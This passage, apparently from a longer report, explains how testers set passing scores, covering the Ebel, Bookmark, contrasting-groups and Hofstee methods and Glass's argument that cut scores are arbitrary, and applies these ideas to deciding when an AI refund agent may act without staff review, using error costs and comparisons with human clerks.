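Robert Ebel's 1972 method reduces the number of estimates judges have to make. Judges first sort the questions by difficulty and by relevance to the work, then estimate what percentage of each group a borderline candidate would get right. Multiplying each percentage by the number of questions in the group and adding the results gives the cut score. *Similarity of the cut score in test sets with different item amounts* describes a version for the Korean medical licensing examination in which judges rated relevance by what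 a physician needs on the first day of work. Questions counted as easy if at least 90% of candidates got them right, and as hard if fewer than 40% did.

Cizek illustrates the calculation with five judges and a 100-question test. The judges expected a borderline candidate to get all of the easy, essential questions right, 70% of the important ones of medium difficulty, and 30% of the hard ones of questionable relevance. The weighted average was 75.26%, so a candidate needed 76 correct answers to pass. Cizek also reports the objection that a test shouldn't contain questions of questionable relevance.

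The retailer could use Ebel's method with the same kind of panel as Angoff's, plus difficulty data from real agents. Sorting tasks by relevance would make the judges consider which mistakes matter, but those mistakes wouldn't count for more in the final score because every task would still be worth one point.

In the *Bookmark* method, judges receive the questions in order of difficulty, easiest first. Each judge reads on until reaching a question that a borderline candidate would probably not answer correctly, and places a marker there. "Probably" usually means a 67% chance. The cut score isn't the number of questions before the marker. A statistical model converts the marker's position into a level of ability, and then into the score expected at that level. In the simplest model, a candidate of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\delta$ correctly with probability

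$$P = \frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}$$

Setting $P$ to 0.67 gives $\theta = \delta + 0.708$. Suppose five tasks have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the judges place the marker after the third. The borderline ability is then 0.708, and adding up the chances of success on all five tasks gives a cut score of 3.1. If "probably" had meant a 50% chance, the same marker would have given a cut score of 2.5. Judges who understood the change would move the marker further on, but Cizek and colleagues say it is an open question whether people can apply such probabilities consistently.

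The usual 67% is too low for most agent permissions. A borderline refund agent might have a better than 67% chance on every task, so the judges would reach the end without placing a marker. They could use 95% instead, if enough agents had attempted each task to show which tasks were slightly harder. The method also assumes that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for every agent. In the airline data that Hardy and colleagues analyzed, some tasks suited particular models or scaffolds, so a single ordering would be only a rough guide.

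### Judging real candidates

Other methods use real candidates instead of an imagined one. In the *borderline group* method, people who know the candidates' work pick out those whose skills are neither quite adequate nor clearly inadequate. The cut score is the group's median test score. If the scores are widely spread, either the judges disagree about what is adequate or they are considering something the test doesn't measure. *Variation in assessment and standard setting practices across UK undergraduate medicine* found that most schools used borderline methods for practical examinations, in which examiners watch students perform clinical tasks. Angoff methods were especially popular for multiple-choice tests.

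A retailer would need a fair number of agents whose work its supervisors had followed closely, and few of those would be borderline. If only three were borderline, with 4, 9 and 20 errors, the median would be 9, but adding one more borderline agent could change it a lot.

The *contrasting groups* method uses all the candidates. Judges who don't know the test scores decide whether each candidate's work is acceptable, and the testers then calculate the acceptable share at each score. Suppose several retailers pool their records of 300 agents that took the same 300-task test. Supervisors review a month of each agent's proposed decisions on live requests, with these results:

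| Errors in 300 tasks | Acceptable agents | Unacceptable agents | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 48 | 2 | 96% |
| 4–6 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 7–9 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| 10–12 | 28 | 22 | 56% |
| 13–15 | 14 | 36 | 28% |
| 16–18 | 4 | 46 | 8% |

If a false pass and a false failure are equally bad, the retailers should pass agents at any score where most are acceptable, which means allowing up to 12 errors. If a false pass is $k$ times as bad as a false failure, the acceptable share has to be at least

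$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

When a false pass is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, the required share is 67% and the limit falls to 9 errors. When it is three times as bad, the share is 75% and the limit falls to 6. Lowering the limit from 12 errors to 6 cuts the number of unacceptable agents that pass from 48 to 11, but raises the number of acceptable agents refused from 18 to 81. The judges' opinions of the agents are the same in each case. Deriving $k$ from actual losses is a separate problem.

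Real percentages seldom fall as steadily as these, so testers usually smooth them, for example by averaging each with its neighbors. Zieky and Perie suggest choosing the smoothing method beforehand, so that no one suspects it was picked for the cut score it produced. They also suggest aiming for at least 100 candidates in each group. The 300 agents meet that target, but if they all run on five underlying models, they may provide much less independent evidence than 300 unrelated agents would.

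Zieky and Perie consider this method the best justified in theory, and the only one that lets testers estimate how often each kind of wrong decision will occur. Licensing bodies can't fully check it against later job performance because people who fail never get a license and so never practice, as Margolis and colleagues note. This problem doesn't arise for agents if staff approve their decisions before any money moves, since supervisors can then judge agents that failed the test as well as those that passed.

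In the *Body of Work* method, judges read everything each candidate produced on the test and sort the candidates without seeing their scores. They typically start with about 30 candidates from across the score range, find the region where they disagree, and sort another 20 to 30 from that region. For refund agents, 30 complete tests would contain 9,000 conversations, so the judges would probably have to read a sample from each agent.

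### Hofstee's compromise

The Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee proposed a method in the early 1980s that combines absolute and relative standards. Each judge gives the lowest cut score they would accept even if everybody failed, the highest they would accept even if everybody passed, and the smallest and largest acceptable failure rates. The testers average the answers and, on a graph of cut score against failure rate, draw a line from the highest cut score and smallest failure rate to the lowest cut score and largest failure rate. A curve on the same graph shows the percentage who would actually fail at each cut score. The recommended cut score is where the line and curve cross.

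Suppose a panel would allow between 6 and 15 errors in 300 and wants between 20% and 60% of agents to fail. If the 300 agents above are spread evenly within each row of the table, the line and the curve cross between 10 and 11 errors. Allowing 10 errors would fail about 44% of the agents. The line and the curve don't always cross, and when they don't, the method gives no cut score.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, had six professors set a standard for the same 250 questions in four ways. On a 100-point scale, the cut scores were:

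| Method | Cut score |
|---|---|
| Angoff | 71.27 |
| Bookmark | 64.49 |
| Ebel | 62.2 |
| Hofstee | 62 |

The judges' answers to Hofstee's questions put the acceptable range at 52.83 to 70, so they would have considered the standard from their own Angoff estimates too high. Results like these are part of the case for calling cut scores arbitrary. They also show why a panel that sets the score with another method might still want to use Hofstee's questions as a check.

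Basing a licensing standard on an acceptable failure rate is hard to reconcile with the rule against controlling how many people pass. The conflict is greater for agents because a retailer, unlike a profession that may need a steady supply of new members, has no reason to approve a certain share of the agents it tests. The failure rate also depends on which developers apply, so the retailer would need scores from a stable and relevant group of agents to use this method.

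### Compensatory and conjunctive rules

All of these methods can produce a single cut score for the whole test. The rule is then *compensatory*, because a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another. A *conjunctive* rule requires the candidate to reach a separate cut score in each area. Zieky and Perie give the example of a student who scores 20 in geometry, where the cut score is 26, and 36 in algebra, where it is 30. The student's total of 56 is just enough to pass under a compensatory rule, but the student fails under a conjunctive one because the geometry score is too low. They consider compensation sensible in many school subjects, but not in an English test for language learners, where reading well shouldn't make up for being unable to speak.

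AI benchmarks use both kinds of scoring. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) grades each answer against a list of criteria and reports both the average share of criteria met and the share of answers that meet every criterion. A model that met four of five criteria on every question would score 80% on the first measure and zero on the second. The benchmark in *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026) adds up weighted points. An answer for learners earns 9 points for language at the right level and loses 10 for offensive content, so good language can make up for most of the penalty.

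Suppose the refund agent's 6 errors fell like this:

| Kind of request | Tasks | Errors | Correct | Conjunctive bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 280 | 1 | 99.6% | 97% |
| Suspected fraud | 20 | 5 | 75% | 90% |
| All requests | 300 | 6 | 98% | None |

The agent passes a compensatory rule that requires 97% overall, but it fails the conjunctive rule. If live requests have the same mix as the test, about 330 of its 400 wrong decisions a month will involve suspected fraud.

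When each type of task has its own bar, each result is based on fewer tasks. With 20 fraud tasks, a 90% bar allows 2 errors, and an agent that errs on 20% of such requests has a 21% chance of passing. With 100 fraud tasks and 10 errors allowed, that chance falls to 0.6%, while an agent that errs on 5% still passes 99% of the time. A retailer that wants a separate bar for fraud therefore has to draw extra fraud tasks, as in the stratified sampling described earlier.

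Each additional bar is also another chance to fail a good agent. One that has a 95% chance of clearing each of ten independent bars has only a 60% chance of clearing them all. A ban on any critical error, such as paying a refund into a stranger's account, has the same effect, because each task is another chance to fail. An agent that makes this mistake once in 1,000 tasks would fail a 300-task test about 26% of the time. If the retailer considers one such mistake in 1,000 tasks unacceptable, the test is too short, because the agent passes it 74% of the time. The retailer can refuse fewer good agents by setting only a few bars, for areas where failure would do serious harm, and letting strong results on the remaining tasks offset weak ones. The examination for senior reactor operators follows this pattern, with a separate bar for the questions specific to their role.

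### Standard setting for AI so far

Published standard-setting studies for AI agents are hard to find, and evaluators have instead borrowed some of their thresholds from other fields. *Measurement Without Validity* criticizes one borrowed threshold that is used to check AI judges. Researchers often measure agreement between judges with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, and accept values above 0.61 because they are labeled "substantial." The labels come from behavioral science, where the raters were people, and the paper calls using them as a standard for AI judges a category error. A kappa of 0.61 might be adequate for comparing two chatbots but far too low for deciding whether an agent may pay refunds.

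A retailer with one agent and no history of others can't use the borderline group or contrasting groups methods. In such cases, Zieky and Perie recommend basing the cut score on judgments about the test questions, then comparing it with real scores and being ready to compromise if the judges' expectations prove unrealistic. The retailer can get real scores by giving its own staff the same test. If experienced clerks averaged 280 correct out of 300 tasks, a panel that had set the cut score at 295 would need to explain why an agent should do so much better.

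## Whether cut scores are arbitrary

One panel might have good reasons to set the refund agent's cut score at 295 when experienced clerks averaged 280, but another might have equally good reasons to choose 285. According to the educational researcher Gene Glass, nothing about competence itself would show which panel was right. In *Standards and Criteria*, Glass (1976) reviewed how schools and licensing boards set passing scores and concluded that each method involved an arbitrary choice at some point. The *Journal of Educational Measurement* published the argument in 1978, along with replies from several leading researchers.

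### Glass's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Competence is continuous. People can be found at every level between complete inability and excellence.
2. No known method finds a natural break in that range, a point below which people fail at the work and above which they succeed.
3. The cut score therefore depends on judgment, and judges disagree widely.
4. Small differences in the cut score can change the results of many candidates.
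5. The cut score is therefore arbitrary, and too much depends on it for an arbitrary choice to be safe.

Glass compared minimal competence to the "minimal lethal dose" in toxicology. That term implied that a certain dose was just large enough to kill most animals of a species and that slightly smaller doses killed none. The toxicologist J. W. Trevan rejected it in 1927 because poisons don't work that way. Similarly, Glass argued, no typing speed above zero separates everyone who can keep a secretarial job from everyone who can't. Anyone who sets a minimum speed has to decide how many exceptions to tolerate.

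Glass called one common method "counting backwards from 100%". A tester wants every answer to be right, accepts that people make mistakes, and subtracts a percentage to allow for them. The educator Ralph Tyler subtracted 15% for "lapses common to all people", while others subtracted 5% or 20%. In Glass's illustration, one expert chooses 95% and 10% of candidates pass, while another chooses 90% and 50% pass.

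Glass also showed how much difficulty can vary within one narrow skill, so how hard it is to reach a fixed percentage depends on the items chosen. In two items on a reading test, second-grade pupils heard a word containing "ir" and had to pick it out from three printed words. For "girl", 88% chose correctly, but for "firm" only 56% did.

Glass thought that more elaborate methods only postpone the arbitrary choice. James Block had proposed choosing the cut score that leads to the best later results. He taught matrix algebra to 91 eighth-grade students, requiring different groups to reach 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% on a mastery test. The 95% standard produced the most learning, but the 85% standard produced the best attitudes toward algebra. Choosing a single cut score from these results requires deciding how much attitudes matter compared with learning.

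Glass allowed one exception. If later results improved up to a certain score and then stopped improving, that score would be a real mastery point. He thought such sharp bends were unlikely, but they may be more likely in the harm an organization's errors cause than in people's abilities. Suppose the retailer's complaints staff can correct only 500 wrong refund decisions a month. With 20,000 requests a month, the harm from errors would start rising faster once the error rate passed 2.5%, even though the agent's competence doesn't change abruptly at that point.

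Glass's best evidence of disagreement between methods was a 1976 study by Andrews and Hecht. Eight judges set a cut score for the same 180 multiple-choice questions from a professional certification exam, once by Ebel's method and once by Nedelsky's. In Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the answers a borderline candidate would recognize as wrong, then assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. The cut score was 69% by Ebel's method and 46% by Nedelsky's.

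Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass under the first standard and 63% under the second. He assumed that scores were roughly normally distributed, with an average of 90 out of 180 and a standard deviation of 22.5. Raising the average to 112.5, halfway between a guessing score and a perfect one, gives pass rates of about 30% and 91%. The pass rates depend heavily on his assumptions, but the gap between the two standards is more than 50 percentage points with either average. The Korean comparison of four methods described earlier produced a smaller spread, from 62 to about 71 points out of 100.

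Glass attacked only cut scores. He did not object to testing people on a well-defined domain of tasks, and he accepted that licensing tests usually correlate with something important. If he is right, the retailer can still estimate that its agent errs on 2% of requests, but it can't learn from the test whether 2% is good enough.

### Considered and capricious judgments

The fifth step is the weakest, because "arbitrary" has two meanings. An arbitrary choice can be one that depends on judgment or one made without good reason. James Popham, Ronald Hambleton and Block replied that cut scores are arbitrary in the first sense but don't have to be in the second. A retailer's 30-day limit on returns is similar. Nothing important changes on day 31, but the retailer can base the limit on how long customers need to try things on and how quickly stock loses value. A three-day limit would be unreasonable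 for most goods, even though no exact point separates reasonable limits from unreasonable ones.

This reply shows that some cut scores are better than others even without a natural break. The practical problem in the fourth step remains, because two careful panels can still reach different results and pass very different numbers of candidates.

Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven also defended cut scores by their consequences. Dorn, in *Cut scores and democracy*, reads Popham as arguing that schools would lose educational benefits without minimum-competency standards. Scriven discussed admissions tests, which may justify a decision if they predict later performance well enough. Dorn objects to a cruder defense he has often heard, that a poorly founded cut score is acceptable if it pushes schools to improve. He argues that this would reform a public institution by deceiving the public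 about what the scores mean. The same objection would apply to a retailer that told customers its agent had met a safety standard when it had chosen the threshold only to encourage vendors to improve.

In a conversation before the article appeared, Scriven had told Glass that having no standards would be worse than having arbitrary ones. Glass answered that "nothing may be safer and better than an arbitrary something." His example was a Florida school district that in 1975 changed its rule for placing pupils in special classes. The old rule required an IQ below 75, while the new one required pupils to meet cutoffs on several indicators at once, and far fewer did. Regular classrooms filled with children whose teachers had no training or materials for them, and the district restored the old rule after a chaotic month.

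Glass thought the district should have reduced the share of pupils in special classes from about 10% to 7% or 8%, watched what happened, and decided whether to continue. More generally, he recommended judging whether performance had improved or declined instead of whether it was good enough. He conceded that someone would still have to decide how large a decline should lead to action.

That advice is useful to a retailer that already relies on an agent. The retailer could lower the number of errors allowed from 9 to 8 and see which agents it now refuses. But a retailer deciding for the first time whether to give an agent authority has no earlier result to compare with. Even without a cut score, it must either let the agent pay refunds without approval or have staff keep approving them, and the reason for its choice would be hidden.

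In a 1994 article, Michael Kane turned the distinction between considered and capricious judgments into a way of checking standards. He separated the performance standard from the passing score, which gives two claims to check. The policy claim is that the performance standard is appropriate for its purpose. The descriptive claim is that candidates above the passing score generally meet the standard and those below it generally don't. The descriptive claim can be factually wrong. People can criticize the policy as too strict or too lenient, but it isn't a fact that could be established by testing.

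Kane described three kinds of evidence for a standard. The retailer could use them as follows:

- **Procedure.** Did the panel understand refunds and agents' mistakes, practice the method, and agree on what a borderline agent does?
- **Internal consistency.** Do the same judges give similar answers on similar tasks, and does a second panel reach a similar cut score?
- **Outside evidence.** Do agents just above the cut score do acceptable work, and does the standard have reasonable consequences?

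No such evidence could prove that 267 correct answers should be enough and 266 should not. It could show that 240 is too few, for example if supervisors found the work of most agents with that score unacceptable. Under Kane's approach, then, some numbers are better than others, but there is usually a range of defensible ones, and somebody with the authority to make policy still has to choose among them.

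### Two long disputes

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American students, has struggled with this choice for half a century. In an early attempt that Glass describes, nine judges said what share of students nationally should correctly answer each of a set of questions in citizenship and social studies. They made more than 5,000 judgments in three days. For about half the questions, they wanted more than 80% of students to answer correctly. They agreed more often than not, but on some questions their answers covered every available category. Students generally did worse than the judges wanted, and Glass asked whether the gap reflected the schools or the judges' hopes.

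The assessment's governing board adopted three achievement levels in 1990: Basic, Proficient and Advanced. The 1993 report for the National Academy of Education that called the Angoff method "fundamentally flawed" evaluated these levels. It found, among other things, that judges set much higher standards for questions requiring written answers than for multiple-choice questions, although both were supposed to represent the same level of achievement.

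A National Research Council report repeated the criticism in 1999, partly because of outside evidence. Fewer than a third of American fourth-graders had reached Proficient in science, yet American fourth-graders as a group had outscored those in nearly every other country on an international science test. Both results could be true if most students elsewhere would also fall short of a demanding standard, but together they make it harder to treat the American figure as proof that schools were failing. Hambleton and other measurement specialists defended the board's procedures.

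Another National Academies review, in 2017, found that the levels were still in use and that federal law still treated them as a trial. It recommended checking and revising the descriptions of what students at each level can do, rather than setting new cut scores, which would disrupt comparisons over time. After decades of use, the existing scores were useful for those comparisons whether or not the original judgments were sound. An agent threshold could become useful in the same way if retailers used it for years to compare products, which is a reason to record how it was originally chosen.

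Bar examinations are easier to compare because many states use the same test. In the late 2010s, passing scores on the Uniform Bar Examination ranged from 260 to 280 out of 400. A candidate who scored 268 would have passed in New York, where the passing score was 266, and failed in Massachusetts, where it was 270. The examination covers general legal principles, so differences in state law can't easily explain the different passing scores.

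Studies of later outcomes have not settled which passing score is best. Robert Anderson and Derek Muller estimated in 2019 that California lawyers with lower bar examination scores were more likely to face professional discipline, and warned that a lower passing score would lead to more discipline. In 2020, Mitchel Winick and colleagues compared states and found no sign that higher passing scores were associated with less discipline. They also found that California's high passing score disproportionately excluded minority candidates. California lowered its passing score that year from 1,440 to 1,390 out of 2,000.

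Both findings could be correct. Scores might predict discipline among lawyers in one state, while differences in how strictly states enforce their rules hide any effect when states are compared. Discipline is also a rough measure of competence, since many mistakes never lead to a complaint. Even a reliable relationship would not identify a cut score if the risk fell steadily as scores rose. A state could use it to estimate how much extra misconduct to expect from a lower cut score, but would still have to weigh that against the lawyers it gained.

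### The borderline agent

Judges can't assume that an agent's skills are correlated, as a clerk's usually are. An agent might detect a complicated fraud but misread the date on an ordinary receipt, so a description of a "just competent" clerk may not match any agent.

The five-task Angoff example from the previous section shows how this can mislead the retailer. The judges' estimates for a borderline clerk gave a cut score of 89%. An agent with a different pattern could have the same expected score:

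| Task | Borderline clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Return in time, with receipt | 99% | 75% |
| Return two days late | 96% | 90% |
| Item arrived broken, no photograph | 90% | 90% |
| One item from a discounted set | 85% | 95% |
| Suspected false claim | 75% | 95% |
| **Average** | **89%** | **89%** |

Suppose 60% of live requests are simple returns with a receipt and each of the other types makes up 10%. In 20,000 decisions, the clerk would make 1,200 errors and the agent 3,600. The panel accepted 89% because it expected most errors to occur on difficult and uncommon requests, but that is not true of this agent.

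Human test-takers vary too. In his account of Nedelsky's method, Glass points out that the borderline student is a statistical abstraction who probably doesn't exist, and that students with the same score reach it in very different ways. Agents differ from humans in this respect only by degree, but the difference can be large enough to make the judges' experience a poor guide. Weighting tasks by their frequency would reveal the problem in this example. The retailer could also ask the panel how many errors it would accept on each kind of request. The panel would need to know about refunds but wouldn't have to imagine a typical borderline agent.

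### Percentages for agents

Proposals for authorizing agents again use round percentages of the kind Glass criticized. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a scheme for regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. The scheme generates test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules, and a language model grades the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios is approved. If it passes between 80% and 95%, an authorized person must review it before deployment, and if it scores lower, the system blocks it. The reviewer decides whether to deploy the agent but doesn't approve each action, so an agent that failed one scenario in five could still be deployed.

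Tuan and Sanyal call the two percentages "illustrative engineering parameters" and acknowledge that they have not calibrated them against incidents in real use. Under their framework, an agent with more autonomy needs a higher pass mark, but they give only one pair of numbers. No agent in their pilot reached 95%. The pilot compared ways of generating scenarios and didn't examine whether agents above 95% cause less harm than agents below it, so its results don't support choosing 95% over 93% or 99%. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform in the study.

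The middle band is sensible because an agent just below 95% gets a closer look instead of the automatic refusal it would get under a single cut score. However, the scheme now requires a justification for two numbers instead of one.

The meaning of 95% also depends on the test scenarios. The scenarios that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote from the structured rules covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements on a checklist. When Tuan and Sanyal ran these scenarios on agents with planted faults, the scenarios exposed 40% of the faults, while scenarios written from plain excerpts of the same material exposed 57%. An agent could therefore pass or fail at 95% depending on which set of scenarios triggered its faults.

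Each set in the pilot contained 30 scenarios. If a certificate used a set that size, an agent that failed one scenario would have a pass rate of 97% and get approval, although the upper bound on its error rate would be about 15%. The rule also counts every failure equally. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Two such misses in 40 scenarios would give a pass rate of exactly 95%, enough for approval, even though the law would hold the bank responsible for a missed match.

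Thresholds for the reliability of graders have similar problems. *Measurement Without Validity* (William Caban, August 2026) rejects agreement labels borrowed from behavioral science and proposes minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha instead. Alpha corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more kinds of ratings. The minimum is 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a system may be deployed.

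These numbers have only slightly better support than the ones he rejects. The 0.67 comes from Klaus Krippendorff's advice on content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories. Krippendorff also recommended 0.80 for firm conclusions, so the strictest mark also follows a convention developed for human raters. Caban gives no derivation for the 0.70 on safety scoring. He also uses 0.70 as the minimum for how closely results with simulated users should match results with real ones, and there he calls it a round-number convention.

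Caban's own study shows how a conventional threshold can still be useful. He and three language models classified 55 papers on AI evaluation, and he concluded that about 80% misused or omitted measures of agreement. But the four raters' alpha on that judgment was only 0.536, below his lowest minimum of 0.67. He therefore reported the 80% with a range of 61% to 84% and put more weight on a simpler finding, that 26 of the papers reported no chance-corrected measure. The raters agreed more closely on which measure each paper reported, with an alpha of 0.834. He limited his claim because of the threshold, even though nothing shows that 0.67 is exactly the right cutoff.

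He warns that such thresholds may become "compliance checkboxes", and reaching 0.80 may not be enough. Suppose two graders check 1,000 of the refund agent's decisions and each marks 20 as errors. If they agree on 16 and each marks 4 that the other doesn't, alpha is about 0.80. Even if all 16 are errors and every error was marked by at least one grader, the true number could be anywhere from 16 to 24. The agent passes either way if the retailer allows 40 errors in 1,000, but if it allows only 20, the result depends on how someone settles the 8 disputed decisions.

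## Deriving a threshold from costs and from human performance

An organization can base its pass threshold on what errors and human review cost it, or on how well people do the same work, rather than picking a round percentage.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose the refund agent errs on a share $p$ of requests, and each error costs the retailer an amount $L$. If the agent acts alone, errors cost $pL$ per request on average. If staff review each decision at a cost of $c$ and catch a share $d$ of the errors, the retailer pays $c$ every time and still loses $(1-d)pL$ to the errors they miss. Acting alone is cheaper when $pL < c + (1-d)pL$, or

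$$p < \frac{c}{dL}$$

With a review cost of $4, an error cost of $200 and reviewers who catch 80% of errors, the break-even rate is 4/160, or 2.5%. The refund agent's observed rate of 2% is below that limit, and its upper bound of 3.9% is above it. For 20,000 requests, the monthly costs are:

| True error rate | Agent acts alone | Staff review every decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $80,000 | $96,000 |
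| 2.5% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 3.9% | $156,000 | $111,200 |

A retailer that cares only about average cost should use the agent's expected error rate, because cost rises in proportion to errors. If the retailer treats every error rate as equally likely before the test, 6 errors in 300 tasks give an expected rate of 2.3%, and letting the agent act saves about $5,800 a month on average. Requiring the upper bound on the error rate to be below 2.5% adds caution to a formula that already counts the cost of errors. That caution may still be sensible if live requests could be harder than the test, or if further testing is cheap.

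The limit also depends on the reviewers. If they caught only half the errors, the limit would rise to 4% and the agent would pass even at the upper bound of its error rate. It would pass only because the reviewing was worse, so the retailer should first ask whether it could improve the reviewing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule and notes that reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly overturned 0.5% of the agent's correct decisions, at the same $200 each, the limit would rise from 2.5% to 3.1%.

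All of this treats errors as separate events. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers agents whose later actions build on earlier ones that nobody checked. If a share $a$ of actions goes unreviewed, the cost per action is

$$T(a) = c(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a)$$

where $h$ is the expected harm from an unreviewed action and $\beta$ measures how strongly errors spread. At a 2% error rate, review would prevent $3.20 of harm per refund request, which is less than its $4 cost. If errors don't spread, the retailer should therefore review nothing. If $\beta$ is 1.5, it should leave only 8% of requests unreviewed, and even that saves just 3 cents per request compared with reviewing everything. One customer's refund seldom affects another's, but an agent that edits a shared database could easily build on its own mistakes.

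### Unequal and irreversible errors

A single error cost is too crude when some mistakes are much worse than others. In the earlier example of requests above and below $500, the break-even rates differ by a factor of 15:

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Agent's error rate | Cost of an error | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 1% | $40 | 12.5% |
| Over $500 | 5% | 20% | $600 | 0.8% |

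The agent should settle ordinary requests alone and send the expensive ones to staff. This costs $35,600 a month, compared with $127,600 if the agent settles everything alone and about $105,500 if staff review everything. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that one error threshold for all cases can't achieve this when error costs differ. If staff have time for only some reviews, they should take the cases where review is expected to save the most money.

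Two agents with the same average loss can also differ greatly in their risk of disaster. Suppose one agent makes a $200 error on 2% of requests. Another makes the same error on only 1%, but once in a million requests it does something that costs $2 million, such as publishing the customer database. Both lose an average of $4 per request, so the break-even formula gives the same result for both. But at 240,000 requests a year, the second agent has a 21% annual chance of causing the disaster, and a 300-task test would almost certainly not reveal the fault.

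An average works for losses that a business absorbs every month and can often correct, but it is a poor guide to harm that nobody can undo, especially when the retailer gets the savings and its customers suffer the harm. An authorizing body can instead cap the chance that such harm happens at all while the permission lasts. If the agent will take $N$ actions and the highest acceptable chance is $\varepsilon$, the rate per action can be at most about $\varepsilon/N$. A 1% cap over a year's requests allows one disaster per 24 million requests. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 72 million error-free tasks, so the retailer would have to prevent the disaster another way, for example by giving the agent access to only one customer's records at a time.

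### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that judgments about the seriousness of error are part of science itself. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence completely verifies one. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient requires much more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

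Choosing a confidence level is a judgment of this kind. For the refund agent, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.5% at 90% confidence, 3.9% at 95% and 4.8% at 99%. An evaluator who reports only that the error rate is below 4% has decided for the retailer how much risk of a false pass is acceptable.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who have to act. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor inoculating children needs more confidence in it than a vet inoculating pet monkeys, so no single verdict on the batch suits both. If the scientist gives them a probability, each can weigh it against the consequences.

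Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 90% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 90%, which again requires judging that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among several difficulties that might be fatal to his own view.

For agents, Jeffrey's practical advice is sounder than his theory of science. With the same review costs, the break-even error rate is 0.25% for a jeweler who loses $2,000 per error and 10% for a discount shop that loses $50. If an agent makes six errors in 300 tasks, the jeweler should refuse it and the discount shop should accept it. A certificate marked only "pass" would mislead the jeweler. Evaluators should therefore report the number of errors of each kind, how they chose and graded the tasks, and upper bounds at several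 confidence levels. The authorizing body should state what it thinks errors cost and choose the limit. Rudner is still right that evaluators can't avoid every value judgment, because they decide which tasks to discard and what counts as an error, but they can at least disclose those choices.

Jeffrey also discussed Wald's rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. He considered it too cautious as a general policy but right in some conditions, and said nobody had explained which conditions. Judging every agent by its upper bound is a milder form of the same caution, and is easier to defend for irreversible harm than for a $200 refund.

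Finding out how much risk an authority will tolerate takes separate work. In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric for Large Language Models*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) present a method, based on risk management in finance, that starts with stakeholders' tolerance for risk. They suggest asking stakeholders to choose between hypothetical trade-offs, but leave the details out of scope and calculate thresholds as if the tolerance were known. They also convert a 5% tolerance for invented answers into a 95% confidence level. The tolerated error rate and the confidence level are separate choices, since a retailer could tolerate 5% errors and still want to be 99% sure that the rate is no higher.

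### Comparing the agent with people

Many authorities avoid putting a price on harm by asking whether the agent does as well as a person. The answer depends on which person they mean. In an earlier example, experienced clerks got an average of 280 out of 300 tasks right, an error rate of 6.7%. Suppose a competent clerk, who is attentive and follows the policy, errs on 3%. The best available process may instead be a clerk reviewing the agent's decisions. If the clerk catches 80% of the agent's errors, about 0.4% of decisions will be wrong.

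| Standard | Error rate to match | Agent's observed 2% | Agent's upper bound of 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clerk | 6.7% | Passes | Passes |
| Competent clerk | 3% | Passes | Fails |
| Agent with a clerk's review | 0.4% | Fails | Fails |

Beating the average clerk is too low a standard if the average clerk isn't good enough. At the costs used above, a 6.7% error rate would justify having a second person check the clerks as well. Requiring the agent to match the best process is too strict, because it ignores the $80,000 a month that review costs. Under that standard, an agent acting alone could never pass as long as reviewers removed more errors than they added.

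But adding a person doesn't always produce the best process. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyzes a study in which clinicians assessed possible melanomas with and without AI support. With support, they scored 0.084 higher than clinicians working alone but 0.021 lower than the AI alone. When the AI also gave explanations, they scored 0.033 lower than the AI alone. The 0.021 difference is only about twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. In a coding benchmark, by contrast, people working with the agent passed 31% of tasks, compared with 19% for people alone and under 1% for the agent alone. A retailer would have to test people alone, the agent alone and the two together on its own requests.

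### Non-inferiority and agreement

Finding no significant difference between an agent and a person doesn't show that they are equally good, because a small test can miss a large difference. If clerks made 1 error in 30 requests and an agent made 4, a standard test would find no significant difference. A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the agent. The tester first chooses a margin, $\Delta$, the largest shortfall that would be acceptable, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the agent is worse by at least that much:

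$$H_0: p_{\text{agent}} - p_{\text{human}} \geq \Delta \qquad H_1: p_{\text{agent}} - p_{\text{human}} < \Delta$$

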